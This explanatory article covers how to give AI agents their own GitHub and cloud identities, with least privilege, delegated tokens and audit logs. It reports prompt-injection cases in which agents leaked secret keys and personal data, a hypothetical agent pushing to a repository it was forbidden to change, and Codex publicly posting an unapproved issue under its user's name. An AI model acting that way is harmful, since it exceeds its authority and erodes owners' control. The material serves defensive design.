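# Separate accounts for AI agents: GitHub and cloud permissions and the limits of write access

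## Accounts, credentials and permissions: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of individual steps. Software teams use agents to write code, trace failures and run infrastructure. Much of this work takes place on services that control access by account, such as GitHub, where teams store code and review changes to it, and the cloud providers whose computers run the finished software. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide which account it uses. An agent using its owner's account can do anything the owner can do there. Giving the agent its own account can restrict what it does, but someone has to set those limits and check that they work.

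Most of the concepts for that job are about fifty years old. They make more sense once you know GitHub's terms, which are newer and easier.

### How a repository changes

A repository is a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. An engineer usually downloads a copy of the repository to her own machine, edits some files, records the edits as a "commit", and sends the commit back to GitHub, which is called "pushing" it. On GitHub, "read access" is permission to pull information from a repository, and "write access" is permission to push changes to it. All GitHub users have read access to every public repository.

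A branch is a parallel version of the files in a repository. The team's accepted version is normally on a branch called "main", and unfinished work is kept on other branches, where it cannot affect main. Merging applies the changes from one branch to another.

A fork is also a parallel version, but it is a separate repository that belongs to whoever made it. Its owner can change anything in it without changing the original. An account needs write access to create a branch in a repository, but usually needs only read access to fork it.

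A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch or fork into another branch. It has its own discussion thread, and the receiving repository's collaborators accept or reject it. It doesn't change the target branch until they merge it. So someone without write access to a repository can still submit a finished change to someone who has it, and much open-source software is written this way.

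A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs. According to GitHub's *Workflows*, a file in the repository defines the job, and an event, a schedule or a person can start it. Typical jobs are testing each pull request, labelling each new issue (a problem report or question posted on the repository), and deploying an application every time the team creates a release. Deployment needs the most attention, because permission to edit a file that determines what goes out to customers gives much more power than permission to edit a text document.

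### An engineer, her agent and three repositories

Suppose an engineer at a software company sets up an agent to help with her work. The agent keeps plans, drafts and records of what it has tried in its own repository, "notes". It must read "library", a repository of code that several teams share, because most of her questions are about that code. It must also read "deploy", whose workflows release the company's software to a cloud account, so that it can explain failed releases. It must never change deploy, which is a controlled repository. The company lets only named people change it because its contents determine what runs.

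The company's goal looks like this:

| | May read | May propose a change | May change directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Engineer, agent | Engineer, agent | Engineer, agent |
| library | All developers, agent | All developers, agent | Library's maintainers, including the engineer |
| deploy | All developers, agent | All developers, agent | Engineer and one named colleague |
| Cloud account | Engineer, colleague, agent | Through a pull request to deploy | Deploy's release workflow |

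The engineer may change all three repositories, but her agent may change only one. The agent may propose changes even to the deploy repository, since a pull request leaves the decision with the engineer and her colleague. However, GitHub can run workflows on a pull request before anyone merges it, so the agent can influence a repository it has no permission to change.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

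To enforce a table like this, a computer must identify who is making each request. Much of the field's language still comes from a 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In it, Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants authorisations a principal, and describe it as therefore "the unit of accountability". If two people share one principal, nobody can tell from the system's records which of them did what.

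A principal can be a person or a program. GitHub intends its user accounts for humans but lets people create one for automation. It attributes each action to the account that took it. Cloud providers also have identities for programs.

A credential is the secret or signed proof, such as a password, that a principal uses to prove who it is. Programs more often use an SSH key, a cryptographic key that identifies a computer to a server, or an access token, a string of characters that replaces a password when a program connects to GitHub. A credential is separate from the principal, so one account can have several tokens, and its owner can cancel one without closing the account. Anyone who steals a token can generally use it just as the owner can.

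Two checks then stand between a request and its effect. Authentication establishes who is asking. Authorisation establishes what that principal may do. Take a single request, in which the agent tries to push a commit to library:

1. The agent's software sends the commit to GitHub along with a token.
2. GitHub checks that the token is genuine and still in force, and looks up the account it belongs to. This is authentication, and the answer is "the agent's account". Had the engineer cancelled the token yesterday, the request would have ended at this point, and the permissions on library would never have come up.
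3. GitHub looks up what the agent's account may do in library. This is authorisation. The account has read access, a push needs write access, and GitHub refuses.

If the agent then sends the same token with a push to notes, authentication works as before and authorisation succeeds. If the agent sends the engineer's token with the push to library, GitHub authenticates the request as the engineer's, finds that she has write access, and accepts the commit. Both checks gave the right answer about the engineer's account, but neither was designed to detect that a program was using it.

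An agent that passes the checks in one place also isn't automatically allowed to act in the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, points out that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it anywhere. The agent is allowed to read library, but someone has to decide separately whether it may paste library's code into an outside service.

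Identity standards are less developed for agents than for people. The *Glossary* for the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that a "subject" can in general be a device or a piece of software, but restricts the word to natural persons for the purposes of the guidelines. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions for industry include basic ones, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that information should be permanent or last only as long as a task.

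### Why an agent is not just another script

Companies have given accounts to programs for decades, but an agent's account needs special thought because the agent chooses which actions to take.

Suppose a script copies documentation from the library repository into the notes repository every night. Anyone who can read code can see that it only reads from the first and writes to the second. If an administrator mistakenly gave the script's account write access to the deploy repository, the script would never use it, because none of its code touches that repository. The mistake would become dangerous only if somebody altered the script or stole its credential.

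An agent given the same surplus permission may use it. Asked by the engineer to get last night's failed release working, it reads the workflow file in deploy and finds a mistyped version number. Pushing a correction is a shorter route to a working release than writing to the engineer, and if the account allows the push, nothing outside the model prevents it. Zhou and Zhang trace the difference between agents and conventional software to where the sequence of operations comes from. A programmer fixes the sequence in conventional software's code, whereas an agent assembles it from text while running, and two routes to the same goal can touch quite different resources. They also point out that a completed task does not show that the agent stayed within what its user authorised, since the agent in this example gets the release working by breaking the one firm rule it had.

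That story involves no attacker, but prompt injection does. It occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its owner. (Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks typed directly to the model.) *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on agent systems, most of which work this way. In one, the attacker hid instructions in a code file. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the file, then read secret keys from the developer's machine and sent them out using "ping", a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but Anthropic had mistakenly let ping run without it. In another, a malicious GitHub issue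 steered Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to a website where the user was already logged in, and then to a page the attacker controlled, where Operator pasted the user's personal details. In both cases the attackers used access the agents already had, so they did not need to steal a password.

People want agents to act on what they read, so having the model ignore all instructions in that material would make agents less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an issue, finds that it depends on another one, and summarises both. Nobody asked for the second summary, but most users would be glad of it. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changed the task, and current agents cannot reliably establish where text came from. As Zhou and Zhang put it, information may influence a decision without granting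 authority. For example, an agent can learn how the code works from a file in library, but nothing in that file can authorise it to change deploy.

A model can get this wrong, and training only changes how often. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a guard refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%. GitHub's authorisation check, by contrast, always rejects a push to library from an account without write access, no matter what the agent has read. But the check applies to the operation, not the reason for it, so in notes, where the agent does have write access, it can't distinguish a push the engineer wanted from one an attacker planted.

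### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

So it matters a great deal which permissions the account has. The standard advice is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, who list it as one of eight design principles, state that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also means that fewer programs need to be checked when there is a question about whether a privilege was misused. They compare the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

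The idea is a little older than their paper. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal memo about an early time-sharing system, Saltzer (1973) credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer reported that he had so far found no case where the principle seriously conflicted with what the system was supposed to do, and he thought most violations came from short-term convenience.

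Least privilege seems harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose permissions to match, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed purpose. It acts on requests in ordinary language, which can change from one minute to the next. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but do nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent no longer needs to write anything. The system should now remove the comment permission without relying on the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written. Wiping the agent's working memory and deriving new permissions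 for each request is secure, but the agent then loses everything it had learned.

More access lets an agent finish more tasks, but this conflicts with the aim of granting only the access it needs. Nobody can say beforehand exactly which access a task will need, because finding out is part of the task. Booth and colleagues include among their open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the replies. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in the title), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

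Giving an agent too little access is also easier to notice than giving it too much. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access by default and grant it only explicitly, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake that allows too much can go unnoticed in normal use. An owner will soon find out if her agent lacks a permission it needs, but she may not discover excess permissions until the agent uses them.

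In practice, an owner can set permissions for the agent's job as a whole and accept that any single task will need less. The table for notes, library and deploy shows this kind of compromise. While the agent is only summarising a file in library, it doesn't need to push to notes, and applying the principle strictly would mean removing that permission until the task is done. The agent keeps it because notes is its own repository and the engineer can tolerate damage there. She can't tolerate damage to deploy, so the agent has no write access to it, even on days when a quick correction would be welcome.

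## Why give an agent its own account

The quickest way for the engineer to set up her agent is to log it in as herself. Within minutes it can read `library` and `deploy` and push to `notes`, and nobody has to create an account or choose permissions. But it can also push to `deploy`. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Fisher and Galluzzo, describes it as common for people to give agents their personal credentials, both at work and at home. People usually give four arguments for a separate account instead, but two of them support an option that takes less work.

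### Borrowed, delegated and separate access

With borrowed credentials, the agent uses an engineer's password, key or token, and GitHub treats every request as hers. With delegated access, the agent uses a token that identifies both the agent and the engineer and lists what she has allowed it to do. With its own account, the agent is a principal, meaning an identity that receives permissions directly.

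| | Borrowed credentials | Delegated token | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the log | The engineer | The agent, acting for the engineer | The agent |
| What she can cancel without locking herself out | The agent's token, if it has one to itself; otherwise nothing | The delegation | The account, or any of its tokens |
| Whose permissions set the limit | The engineer's | The engineer's, cut down to what she delegated | The agent's |

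Suppose the engineer changes teams and the company removes her write access to deploy. An agent with borrowed credentials loses that access at the same time. So does an agent with a delegated token, if the service checks her current permissions on each request instead of accepting the token until it expires. An agent with its own account keeps its access until somebody removes it.

An agent with its own account can also have access that the person instructing it lacks. Suppose a contractor can use the notes repository but can't read the deploy repository. He leaves a request in notes asking how releases work, and the agent answers with passages from deploy's files. Security researchers call such a program a "confused deputy", because someone with less authority has got it to use its authority on their behalf. Delegation avoids this problem if the agent uses the contractor's permissions whenever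 it works for him.

Another weakness of borrowing an account is that the service can't distinguish the agent from the account's owner. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens all the patient records, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had been identified as text-only, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

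### How a delegated token works

When someone lets a new calendar app read her existing calendar, the two services typically use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth 2.0 fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program then calls one service. An agent may act hours after a person approved its access, and may go through several services in a single task. Developers who use the standard unmodified end up either having the agent reuse the user's token, which again means borrowing the user's access, or giving the agent a permanent key with broad access.

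South and colleagues set out what a better token should let a service verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs for what it is trying to do. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a companion standard for proving who a user is. Their design has three parts:

1. A token identifies the user. It comes from the service she normally logs in through.
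2. A second token identifies the agent and describes its properties.
3. A delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and under what restrictions. The user signs it cryptographically.

The signature stops the agent from giving itself more permissions. If the agent edits the delegation token, the contents no longer match the signature and the service can reject the request.

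*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a sample token for an assistant that manages email. The token identifies the agent as "agent_instance_789" and the person it works for as "user_456". It lists three capabilities (reading email, drafting email and viewing the calendar) and expires after 24 hours. Sending email isn't on the list, so a mail service that enforced the token's limits would let the agent draft a reply, but the user would have to send it.

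All this works only if services support such tokens. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format yet includes a chain of delegation that an outsider can verify cryptographically. A company that wants to separate its agents from its staff today will therefore often end up giving the agents their own accounts.

### Four reasons for a separate account

Suppose a commit to deploy appears at three in the morning under the engineer's name. If her agent uses her credentials, nobody can tell from GitHub's log which of them made it. Her colleagues may blame her for the agent's mistakes, and she can deny her own by blaming the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this undermines "non-repudiation", the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on it heavily.

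The agent's software may keep a record of the commands it ran, which could show whether the agent or the engineer made a change. But if that record is on a machine they both control, it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts them. So attribution is a good reason for a separate account, with two qualifications. The account's name doesn't reveal who gave the instruction, which matters once several developers share one agent. The agent also has to use the account. Many developers run agents on their own laptops, under their own user accounts, with keys stored in local files. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that an agent in that position can impersonate the user and may also exploit stray credentials. They suggest running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. If the engineer creates an account for her agent but leaves her own keys where it can find them,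 her name in the log is still weak evidence that she made the change.

Being able to revoke an agent's access is a weaker reason to give it its own account. If the agent starts misbehaving, the engineer wants to stop it without interrupting her own work. She can't do that if it has her password, since changing the password interrupts her too. But she could issue a token for the agent alone and cancel only that, which doesn't require a separate account. The account becomes useful when nobody is sure which credentials the agent has. Suspending it stops the agent from using any of that account's tokens, whereas suspending the engineer's account would stop her as well.

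*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token from its user's account. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and they work in any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools. A separate account with access to only that repository would remove most of the excess access, but so would a newer type of token on the user's own account, restricted to reading that repository.

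A separate account at least starts from the default refusal that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, since it has no access to a private repository until someone grants it. If the engineer starts from her own access and cuts it down, she has to think of everything the agent shouldn't have, and anything she forgets stays available. Her access will probably also grow over the years, and an agent with an unrestricted token from her account will get each new permission when she does.

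The last reason is to keep a change's author separate from its approver. Many teams accept a change to a repository like deploy only after someone other than its author has approved it, and software can enforce this only by comparing accounts. Suppose the engineer's colleague opens a pull request to deploy, and the engineer's agent approves it using her credentials. The record shows that two people agreed to the release, although only one looked at it. An agent with its own account can't approve the change unless someone has made that account an approver. Without separate accounts, the software can't distinguish the agent's approval from the engineer's. Separate accounts still don't guarantee a second opinion, because an owner may be able to approve her own agent's work.

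Attribution and approval depend on the agent having a distinct identity, which a delegated token could provide as well as a separate account. An engineer who only wants to be able to revoke the agent's access and limit its permissions can mostly do so with a restricted token on her own account.

### An account with the owner's permissions

The main objection is that a separate account may not limit anything. Suppose the company creates an account for the agent and, to save time, adds it to every group the engineer belongs to. The agent can still push to deploy, and if it follows a malicious instruction in a file, it can do the same damage as before. Security is even slightly worse, because there is now one more account whose credentials would let a thief change deploy.

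The objection is correct about preventing damage. The company has gained a log that distinguishes the agent from the engineer and a way to stop one without the other, and both mostly help after something has gone wrong. Fisher and Galluzzo make the related point that moving to modern authorisation systems doesn't automatically fix overly broad access, because poor implementation and the gradual build-up of permissions can reproduce it.

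The separate account is still useful, though. The engineer needs write access to deploy for her own work, so the company can't remove it from her account to restrict her agent. It can remove that access from the agent's account at any time without affecting her work. She could restrict the agent's token instead, but she would have to issue the right token every time. With a separate account, an administrator can set a limit that no token the agent receives will exceed.

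### A lasting identity or permissions for each task

People still disagree about whether permissions should belong to the agent or to the task. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends making each agent a principal with its own identity and a specific scope. The alternative is to attach permissions to the current task, so that they disappear when the task ends and don't accumulate in a long-lived agent identity.

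The argument for setting permissions per task is least privilege, which a single set of permissions for all of an agent's work can only approximate. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, a token that can only read one repository is enough to summarise its issues. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that may involve another repository. An identity that covers all three tasks gives the agent write access while it is summarising issues that strangers may have written.

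The main argument for a lasting identity is that it keeps an agent's records together. If each task ran under a new, unlinked identity, an administrator who wanted to know everything the engineer's agent did in March would have to piece it together from records under hundreds of names. A list of accounts that may approve changes to deploy also only works if the accounts stay the same from week to week.

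These arguments are about different things, so it seems possible to satisfy both. The agent can have one lasting account, which identifies it in the log and limits what it may ever do. For each task, it gets a short-lived token with a small part of the account's permissions. In the engineer's case, the account could read library and deploy, and write to notes. A token for summarising a file in library would allow only reading library, for an hour. Parkinson and colleagues propose an arrangement of this kind, in which the agent normally has a small set of permissions and can temporarily borrow more, within limits its owner has set.

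The combination fails if the agent can issue its own tokens. An agent with a permanent key to its whole account could create a broader token at any time, including on instructions from a malicious file. Parkinson and colleagues therefore have a separate component issue the credentials, and they treat the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile. Somebody also has to estimate what each task needs, and Parkinson and colleagues note that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too broad, the outer limit on the account still keeps the agent out of deploy.

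### What NIST has proposed

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues left this question open, but they were more definite about wanting to identify both the agent and the user. They want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, and they would use existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 to grant rights and enforce decisions based on the agent's identity. Delegation would link specific users to specific agents, so that someone remains accountable for what the agent does, and logs would link each action to the agent that took it.

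Many of the paper's questions concern the connection between agent and human. They include how an agent can prove its authority to take a specific action, how to tie its identity to a person's when that person has to approve something, and how to trace an action back to a human authorisation in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Another question is how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. One of the paper's three possible test cases is software development and deployment, which is the engineer's situation. The project would start with agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over both the agent and the systems it uses, and would set aside agents that arrive from outside.

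The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Fisher and Galluzzo based their August post on those responses and on discussions with people in the field. They report that organisations and vendors of identity systems agree on treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This agreement should carry somewhat less weight because many of the vendors are already building such products. For example, SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds identity wallets and credential platforms.

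The rest of the post lists bad habits that identity specialists have fought for decades and that agents are bringing back. Besides sharing credentials, these include giving agents keys that never expire, granting broad access, and asking humans to approve so many requests that they click "allow" without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that an agent that can ask its user for more information may ask for her password. With that password, it can impersonate her, whatever account it started with.

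In October NIST published ten design principles that favour combining a lasting identity with temporary permissions. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have an accountable identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, while its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to test the principles in demonstrations and eventually publish a practice guide with worked examples.

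### The issue that nobody approved

In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, Balić describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work overnight on a fault in some firmware, the software built into a device. He was testing the firmware in an emulator called Wokwi, where start-up kept stalling. Codex could run the emulator and use GitHub's command-line tool, which was logged in as Balić. When it had nothing left to try, it opened a public issue in a Wokwi repository under his name.

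The bug report was decent, with steps to reproduce the fault and logs from both the failing program and a working one. But Balić had never approved it, and he had to explain himself when Wokwi's maintainer asked whether he had solved the problem. The maintainer took it well. Balić thinks another maintainer might have called the report spam or banned the account. He also thinks the report could have contained proprietary code or passwords.

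Balić had told Codex to solve the problem, and reporting a suspected bug is a normal way to make progress. No attacker was involved, and Codex didn't get around any restriction. Balić blames his setup, in which running a test and posting in public were both commands the agent was allowed to run.

If Codex had used its own account, the issue would have appeared under that account's name. If the name or profile made it clear, the maintainer could have seen that he was dealing with an agent. He could also have blocked it without blocking Balić. Balić could have looked up everything the agent had posted and suspended it while keeping his own account. He would still have been responsible, since GitHub's terms hold the person who sets up a machine account responsible for its actions.

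A separate account would have put the correct name on the issue but wouldn't have prevented it. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue in a public repository that accepts them, so Codex wouldn't have needed permission from Wokwi. The same logs would have been public, and the maintainer would have spent the same time on them. Giving Codex a token that couldn't open issues, or no GitHub access at all, would have prevented the issue, but then Codex couldn't have reported a bug even when Balić wanted it to.

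Balić proposes separate accounts, but asks what happens if someone has thousands of agents. He also wants GitHub to label what agents create so that maintainers can filter it. He considers an approval step the most important fix: the agent drafts the report, and a human decides whether to publish it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it. Balić could close the issue after it was published, but the maintainer had already read it.

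The problem with approval steps is that people stop reading what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many of those approvals were careless, but it suggests that an approval step works best when it is rare. Codex could have run its tests all night without asking for approval, then asked Balić in the morning about the one action that strangers would see.

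## The identities GitHub offers an agent

Codex opened the Wokwi issue with a login that Balić had already set up on his machine. GitHub offers seven main alternatives. Some give the agent its own identity, which appears in the log, while others only give it a restricted credential for someone else's account.

### Personal access tokens

A personal access token is an access token that a user generates in her own account settings. It acts as that user, so creating one for an agent doesn't give the agent its own identity. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do whatever its owner can do, except what its settings exclude. If the engineer gives her agent a token that can only open issues in notes, those issues still appear under her name.

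The newer type is the "fine-grained" token. The engineer chooses one user or organisation whose repositories it covers, then particular repositories, then permissions such as reading files or writing issues. The same permissions apply to every repository she chose, so her agent would need two tokens, one to read the library and deploy repositories and another to write to notes. A fine-grained token can last up to a year or have no expiry date, though an organisation can set a maximum. An organisation can also require an administrator to approve each token, and until then the token can read only public material.

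The older "classic" token has much broader settings. It covers every repository the user can access in her organisations, as well as her personal ones, so the engineer couldn't limit it to library. Organisation owners can view and revoke individual fine-grained tokens, but they can't view classic ones directly. They can ban classic tokens from the organisation or revoke one whose value they know. If the organisation uses GitHub Enterprise Cloud and enforces single sign-on (one company login for many services), they can also block a specific classic token from the organisation's resources.

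People still use classic tokens because fine-grained ones can't do everything. For example, a fine-grained token can't contribute to a public repository if its user isn't a member there. GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) listed that gap, and the documentation still does. The gap may be an advantage for an agent. With only a fine-grained token for Balić's account, Codex probably couldn't have opened the Wokwi issue.

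A fine-grained token can still be too broad if its creator accepts the suggested settings. GitHub's ready-made link for creating a token that can update code and open pull requests also selects permission to edit workflow files. GitHub suggests in a note that users remove this permission if they don't need it, but an engineer in a hurry could easily miss the note.

Both types of personal access token stop working on a repository when their user loses access to it. If an engineer leaves the company, her agent loses access too, and any of its jobs that her colleagues rely on will fail. This is one reason GitHub recommends these tokens for testing and short-lived scripts, but not for long-lived integrations.

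GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a token's ID among the fields an event can have. If the agent has its own token, an administrator can use that ID to separate the agent's actions from what the engineer did in her browser. Outsiders such as Wokwi's maintainer see only the engineer's name.

### Machine users

A machine user is an ordinary user account that a person registers for automation. It has its own username, and an organisation can give it a different role in each repository, such as read access to `library` and `deploy` and write access to `notes`. It connects with an SSH key or its own personal access token. The token acts as the machine account, so the agent's actions appear under the agent's name.

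The version of GitHub's terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026 permits these accounts only if a human creates each one, accepts the terms on its behalf and provides a valid email address. Several people may direct a machine account, though they may not share a personal login. The owner remains "ultimately responsible" for the machine account's actions. Each person may have only one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. That partly answers Balić's question about somebody with thousands of agents, who can't register a free account for each of them.

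A machine user also takes up a paid seat on GitHub Enterprise, and the customer must protect its password. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* explains that only organisations can restrict a machine user to reading. In a repository that belongs to a personal account, every collaborator can also write, so a developer working alone would have to move her code to an organisation to give a machine user read-only access.

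A company can add the machine user to its organisation as a member, or give it access to particular repositories as an "outside collaborator", which doesn't belong to the organisation. GitHub doesn't let outside collaborators use fine-grained tokens on an organisation's repositories, so the agent would need a classic token or an SSH key. A member can use fine-grained tokens, but it may also receive whatever access all members get.

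The machine user's account stays open when the engineer leaves, so the agent can keep working. But she is the person responsible for the account under GitHub's terms, and she may be the only one who knows its password. The company should transfer the account to someone else before her last day.

### A GitHub App acting as itself

A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity. A company registers the app, gives it permissions and installs it on chosen repositories. Nobody can sign in to it, because it has no password. Its actions appear under a bot's name, such as @jenkins-bot in GitHub's example.

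The agent gets access in four steps:

1. The company generates a private key for the app and stores it on a server.
2. The server uses the key to sign a short message identifying the app, called a JSON web token.
3. GitHub checks the signature and returns an "installation access token".
4. The agent uses that token for up to an hour, after which the server has to request another.

The server can request a token that covers fewer repositories or has fewer permissions than the app, but it can't request more. If it doesn't specify any limits, GitHub issues a token with all the access the app has, so somebody has to remember to narrow each request.

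The private key should stay on the server, where the agent can't reach it. Parkinson and colleagues use a separate component to issue credentials for the same reason.

Customers of Buildkite, a company whose service builds and tests software, run build jobs on their own machines using programs called "agents", which have nothing to do with AI. Each agent needs to download code, so customers have usually given every machine an SSH key or a personal access token. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes how Buildkite can instead give the machine a GitHub App token that can read the contents of one repository. The token can't push commits and expires an hour after GitHub issues it, which limits what a thief could do with it. The app's private key never reaches the machine.

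An AI agent could read the library in the same way. But the arrangement moves the broad access to Buildkite, because customers must install the version of its app that can access their code. They then have to trust Buildkite to issue only narrow tokens. The feature is off by default, so customers keep their old keys unless they turn it on.

An app has a single set of permissions for all the repositories where an organisation installs it, and GitHub allows only one installation of each app per organisation. An app that can write to the notes repository and read the deploy repository can therefore also write to deploy, unless every token it issues has narrower permissions than the app. Editing workflow files requires a separate permission, but a release can depend on many other files in deploy. Registering two apps is a more reliable solution.

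The app stays installed when the person who installed it leaves, so its work continues and it keeps its access until somebody removes it. During a major security incident, the owners of some enterprises can delete all their users' tokens and keys at once, but GitHub warns that this doesn't affect installation tokens, deploy keys or the tokens that workflows receive. To cut off an agent that uses an app, an administrator has to suspend or uninstall the app.

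### A GitHub App acting for a user

The same kind of app can act for a person who has authorised it, using a "user access token". The token allows only what both the app and the user are allowed to do. It is GitHub's nearest equivalent to the delegated tokens that South and colleagues proposed.

The engineer, for example, is allowed to push to the deploy repository. If the company has given the app permission only to read files, the agent can read deploy on her behalf but can't push to it. If an app has permission to write files and is installed on the library repository, where most developers have only read access, the agent can push there for a maintainer but not for one of those developers.

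The rule also applies to whole repositories. In GitHub's example, the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, so the token works only in B. This would stop the contractor from using the agent to read deploy, if the agent used a token for him rather than its own.

The user authorises the app in a browser. A program without a browser can show her a code to enter on GitHub's website. The app then gets a token that normally lasts eight hours and a "refresh token", valid for six months, that it can use to get new ones. An agent can therefore keep acting for her long after the first eight hours without asking again. The app's developer can also turn off token expiry.

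A developer can restrict a user access token to one repository by including that repository's ID in the request. If the app or the user can't access that repository, GitHub ignores the restriction rather than refusing the request. A wrong ID could therefore give the token broader access than the developer intended without anyone noticing.

GitHub attributes what the agent does with such a token to the user. The agent's comments appear with her picture and a small badge for the app. In the audit log, GitHub lists her as the actor and records separately that the request came through an app. A maintainer can therefore see that software was involved, which Wokwi's maintainer couldn't tell from Balić's name. But the company can't rely on these tokens to keep a change's author separate from its approver, because GitHub treats the agent's requests as the user's.

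If a user loses access to a repository, the agent also loses access when acting for that user. Each person has to authorise the app separately, so the agent can still act for the others after one developer leaves.

### Keys for one repository and tokens for one job

A deploy key is an SSH key that GitHub attaches to one repository instead of to an account. It is read-only unless the person adding it allows writing. GitHub states that a deploy key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access.

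A deploy key suits a server that downloads one project and does little else. It has no expiry date and usually no passphrase, so anyone who copies the file can use it. It keeps working after the person who created it leaves. The engineer would need a different key for each of her three repositories. The agent couldn't use these keys to open a pull request, because they work only with Git.

When someone turns on GitHub Actions in a repository, GitHub installs an app there that gives each workflow job a new installation token, called GITHUB_TOKEN. The token works only in the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job ends, or after 24 hours if the job is still running. Jobs can run for up to six hours on GitHub's machines and up to five days on a company's own. Nobody can revoke the token by hand, but an administrator can stop GitHub from issuing new ones by turning off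 Actions.

If the engineer ran her agent as a workflow in notes, this token could let it update notes but wouldn't let it read the company's private code in library or deploy. The agent's commits would usually carry the name github-actions[bot], which other workflows use too. An employee's departure wouldn't affect the token, since it doesn't belong to a person. (A workflow can also exchange its identity for temporary access to a cloud account, which requires separate permissions there.)

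To reduce the risk of endless loops, GitHub doesn't start new workflows in response to most things a workflow does with this token. If the agent's job pushes a commit to notes, the push doesn't start the job again. The exceptions are two event types meant for starting workflows deliberately.

### Agents that GitHub hosts

All these options are for agents that the company runs itself. GitHub also hosts agents, including its own Copilot cloud agent, which has built-in limits on what it can change.

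In June 2026, GitHub introduced "agent apps", which are GitHub Apps from partner companies with an agent attached. A user can assign an issue to the agent, mention the agent in a pull request comment or give it a task directly. The agent might look for security vulnerabilities or analyse product usage data. Someone must first install the app and enable its agent features. If the organisation belongs to an enterprise, an administrator must also allow agent apps. Each user then authorises the app to act on their behalf.

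According to GitHub's documentation, agent apps are in public preview and built by partners. GitHub has announced that it will let anyone build them, including teams that want an internal tool. The engineer may eventually be able to run her agent this way, but she can't plan on it yet.

GitHub also lets users assign work to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, again in public preview. When an administrator enables one, GitHub installs an app for it, called "anthropic code agent" or "openai code agent". The app's actions appear in the audit log, but GitHub doesn't show the app in the account's list of installed apps, so an administrator who checks only that list will miss an agent that can act in the company's repositories. The settings that enable these hosted agents don't govern agents running locally in the code editor Visual Studio Code, so turning Codex off on GitHub wouldn't necessarily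 stop a developer from using it on her laptop.

### How the audit log identifies an agent

For agents like these, the log can identify both the agent and the person behind it. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes three fields:

- `actor_is_agent` is true when an AI agent took the action.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the session in which the agent took it.
- `user` contains the name of the person who started it.

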